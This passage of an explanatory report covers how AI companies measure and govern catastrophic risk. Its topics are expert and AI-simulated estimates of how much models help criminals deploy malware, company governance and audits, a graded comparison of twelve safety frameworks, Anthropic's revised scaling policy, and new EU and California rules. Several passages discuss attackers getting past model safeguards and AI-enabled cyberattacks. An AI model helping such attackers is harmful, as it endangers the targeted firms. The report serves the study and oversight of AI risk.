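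Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to narrow the gap by asking specialists what a Cybench score means for real attacks. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a company in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms, and installs malware (harmful software) to steal data or demand a ransom. They studied one step of the attack, creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

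The researchers chose five Cybench challenges of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each challenge, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five to discuss it in their group, and two and a half to revise it. One expert put the chance at 75% for the easiest challenge, then cut it to 30% after hearing the others.

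The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the criminals' chance of success at this step from 25% to 30–35%. With a model that could solve the hardest Cybench challenges, they estimated 40–65%. Today's best models can solve those challenges, so by these estimates the step is 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed with them as without AI. If the 0.4% in the invented example were the figure for attacks without AI, and nothing else changed, the safeguards would have to stop 92–95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

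Only seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. For the fourth challenge, the published table contains five final estimates: 55%, 60% and 60% from one group, and 33% and 33% from the other. The group with the higher estimates thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model, while the other group thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle.

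A company's threshold would depend on which group's estimates it used. Campos and colleagues suggest a KRI based on the challenge a model would have to solve to raise the criminals' chance by ten percentage points, in this case to 35%. The first group's average estimate was already above 35% at the second challenge, which took the fastest humans 42 minutes. The second group's average was still below 35% at the fourth challenge, which took the fastest humans about four hours. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more hacking puzzles won't settle the disagreement, and they recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

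In their December 2025 study of cybersecurity risks, Murray and colleagues extended the method to nine whole scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each had to make about 50 estimates, which took too long to repeat for every scenario, so for the other eight the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts.

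In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, but this may partly reflect a flaw in the method. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges that left out the rare, very costly attacks. Where the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

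Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the malware study with panels of AI models. Fritz had also worked on the December study. The two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the group with the higher estimates. Nobody knows the true probability, so this doesn't show that the higher group was right. The AI panels did well on questions with known answers, such as predicting an AI system's score on a hacking test from the scores of other systems. But predicting test scores is probably much easier than predicting what criminals will achieve with a new tool.

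The December study also leaves out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, because determined attackers could still get around the protections on leading models. Their results connect a KRI to a level of risk, but don't show how much a KCI would lower it. To account for safeguards, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past them. In the invented example, that chance must be no more than about 13% for the model to be within the company's tolerance, and the company would need a reliable estimate of it before making that claim.

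## Who decides, who checks, and how twelve companies scored

In the last example, a company was within its tolerance if no more than 13% of attackers got past its safeguards. If its staff estimate 10%, they may be right, but they may also be keen to release the model. Campos and colleagues therefore want different people to make the decision, challenge it and check it.

### One release decision

The decision starts with the risk owner for cyberattacks, a senior manager who must keep that risk within the tolerance. Without a named owner, everyone could assume somebody else was dealing with it. Campos and colleagues also recommend a senior committee devoted to risk, with go/no-go rules written in advance so managers don't make them up as a release date approaches. A risk register is a running record of each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, and the work still to do.

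A chief risk officer then challenges the decision. She might ask whether the 10% figure comes from a test in which attackers gave up after one try. She owns no risks herself, because a manager who owns a risk and is under pressure to release the model has a reason to accept a convenient estimate. A central risk team, which in most industries is the enterprise risk management (ERM) function, supports her and prepares information for the board.

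The chief risk officer advises the managers, who make the decisions. If they go ahead over her objection, a board committee can demand an explanation. The committee's job is to stop executives from sacrificing the company's long-term interests to this year's results.

Internal auditors check whether the process worked as described. They might discover, for example, that the company tested its safeguards on an older version of the model. They are employees, but they report to the board's audit committee instead of the managers whose work they examine. External auditors add technical expertise that the internal team may lack. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative".

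None of this helps if an engineer knows about a problem and keeps quiet, or if a manager leaves it out of a report. If each of four layers of management passes on 70% of the bad news it receives, only 24% reaches the top. Campos and colleagues therefore want a speak-up culture, in which staff can report problems anonymously and without retaliation.

Outsiders need information too. Listed companies in the United States already disclose the risks they face. Campos and colleagues want AI companies to also disclose the risks they impose on society, describe their governance, and report incidents to regulators or industry bodies.

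### Checking a company against its own rules

Murray also worked on a more limited check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with 13 co-authors, proposes that outsiders review whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A company that promises to test its models every six months and does so with poor tests could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

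The limited check is still worth doing. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their bosses. Some companies also judge acceptable risk partly by what their rivals release, so a check showing that a rival is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to cut corners.

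The main drawbacks of outside review are the money and staff time it takes and the security risk it creates. A reviewer who sees how a company protects its model weights could leak that information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside contractors and suppliers caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Companies can limit this risk by restricting and logging what reviewers read. A careless review could also give false reassurance.

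A review's value depends on its design. In the least demanding version, one of the four big accounting firms reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't wait for the result before releasing anything. Power's complaint about audit trails would apply to this version. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and inspect systems every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

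### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and their co-authors graded twelve companies' frameworks in an assessment first published in December 2025 and later revised. They turned the process that Campos and colleagues describe into 65 weighted criteria and scored each company on all of them. A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partial and limited treatment, 50% for moderate treatment and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

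Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These totals are low, but the criteria describe an ideal that nobody has reached. Murray and his co-authors therefore also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. For three governance roles, for example, Anthropic scores 75% for its risk officer, 25% for board oversight and 0% for a management risk committee, an average of 33%. OpenAI scores 90% for board oversight and 0% for the other two, an average of 30%. G42 scores 90% for its management committee. A company that copied the best commitment for each role would average 85%.

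Across all 65 criteria, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The four parts of the assessment count equally.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | Anthropic, 49% |
| Mitigation | 21% | 54% | 33 | Anthropic, 41% |
| Identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% | 31 | OpenAI, 32% |
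| Tolerances and indicators | 17% | 39% | 22 | OpenAI, 28% |

Governance probably has the widest gap because companies can copy most of it from other industries. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and auditors for decades, and at least one AI company has promised something similar for most of the roles. Tolerances and indicators have the lowest ceiling, which suggests that the methods for them don't exist yet. This fits the earlier finding that nobody can yet show that a given safeguard keeps risk below a given limit.

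The ceiling is somewhat inflated, though, because it takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, which keeps the graders' over-generous scores and discards their harsh ones. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score comes from a company outside the five that Murray and his co-authors consider the leading developers. A company with less capable models may find it easy to promise safeguards that it doesn't expect to need soon.

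### Where the frameworks fall short

Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three score no more than 10%. OpenAI used to do better, as an early version of its framework set up a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk.

Every company scores below 25% on risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of that harm it would accept. xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, also without a probability, and sets no tolerance for loss of control.

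Eight companies score 0% on having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic scores well, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though the graders couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, score 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scores highest on internal audit, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit.

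Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both weakened some commitments. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, which the new version replaces with an "appropriate governance function". The earlier threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the new one contains no figure. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

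xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft, and the final framework in August omitted them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. Murray and his co-authors acknowledge that changes like these can reflect learning, and that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. But neither company explained its changes, and in xAI's case the timing looks bad.

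### How far to trust the scores

Google DeepMind objected to an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, in July 2025, which used the same number of criteria. The company said the ratings didn't take all of its safety efforts into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

Murray and his co-authors deliberately grade only a company's framework because it is the company's formal commitment, and they think companies should make the practices on their list public. SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, covered everything a company had published, which favoured companies that publish a lot. Grading only the framework affects the ranking. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that counts a wider range of evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta comes out slightly ahead in their ratings.

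A company can also do less than it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Cumming (2025) describes a wider failure to keep such commitments in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that commissions an expert panel to rate AI companies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, though they give a reasonable idea of what outsiders can hold the company to.

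The grading also involves judgement. One researcher scored three parts of the assessment and another scored governance, then two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. Reviewing somebody else's scores is a weaker check than grading the same document separately. Some of the scores are hard to defend. On leadership's commitment to safety, xAI gets 50%, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", which any company could write, while Google DeepMind gets 10%.

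The ranking also depends on weighting the four parts equally. Without governance, OpenAI leads with about 33%, Anthropic falls to 29%, and G42 drops from third place to fifth. No company scores above 34% either way, so the finding that the frameworks have large gaps is much more robust than the order of the companies.

Three of the graders, including Murray, helped write the framework that the criteria came from. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The graders disclose SaferAI's role and have published over 100,000 words explaining their scores and suggesting improvements, so readers can check individual decisions. Readers may still disagree with the criteria themselves. For example, someone who thinks numerical tolerances for AI are meaningless would not fault the companies for lacking them.

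The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found some of these gaps. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

The scores for Anthropic, which came first, are already out of date because they cover the May 2025 version of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

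Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer, so if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument has some force, but each company can make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that some other newer policies also make action depend on what competitors do, and the Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

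Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It may also pause at other times.

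Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Murray and his co-authors, by contrast, recommend setting a risk tolerance in advance. A company that weighs risks against benefits afterwards can accept a higher risk each time. The section headings of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) state the main conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". In one section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the risk assessment, which is hardly an independent check.

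Anthropic's governance has become stronger in other respects. If Anthropic relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, must both approve the Risk Report. The trust can also order an external review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They assess whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk is sound, which the yearly compliance review it has kept does not.

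Two weaknesses remain. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to release, so the officer can't be the independent challenger that Campos and colleagues want. The external reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may come after the decision.

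Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The review requirement refers to individual models, so the filing alone may not trigger it.

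Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This shows that a leading company can hold back products without a law forcing it to. But a pause in general release is narrower than the pause in development that Campos and colleagues call for when safeguards fall short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

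### From promises to legal duties

Two sets of rules now require parts of this practice. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it must submit frameworks that meet set criteria. The Code asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and assuring that this management works. This structure is close to the one Campos and colleagues describe.

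California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

Neither set of rules defines how much risk is too much, so companies still choose their own tolerances. SB 53 may encourage them to promise less, since a company can't easily break a promise that it "may" do something. A $1 million fine is small for a company that spends billions on its models, although a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could hurt it more.

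Anthropic uses separate compliance documents for legal requirements that differ from its voluntary policy. This lets it set ambitious goals without making each one a legal duty, but readers have to look beyond the policy to learn which promises a regulator can enforce.
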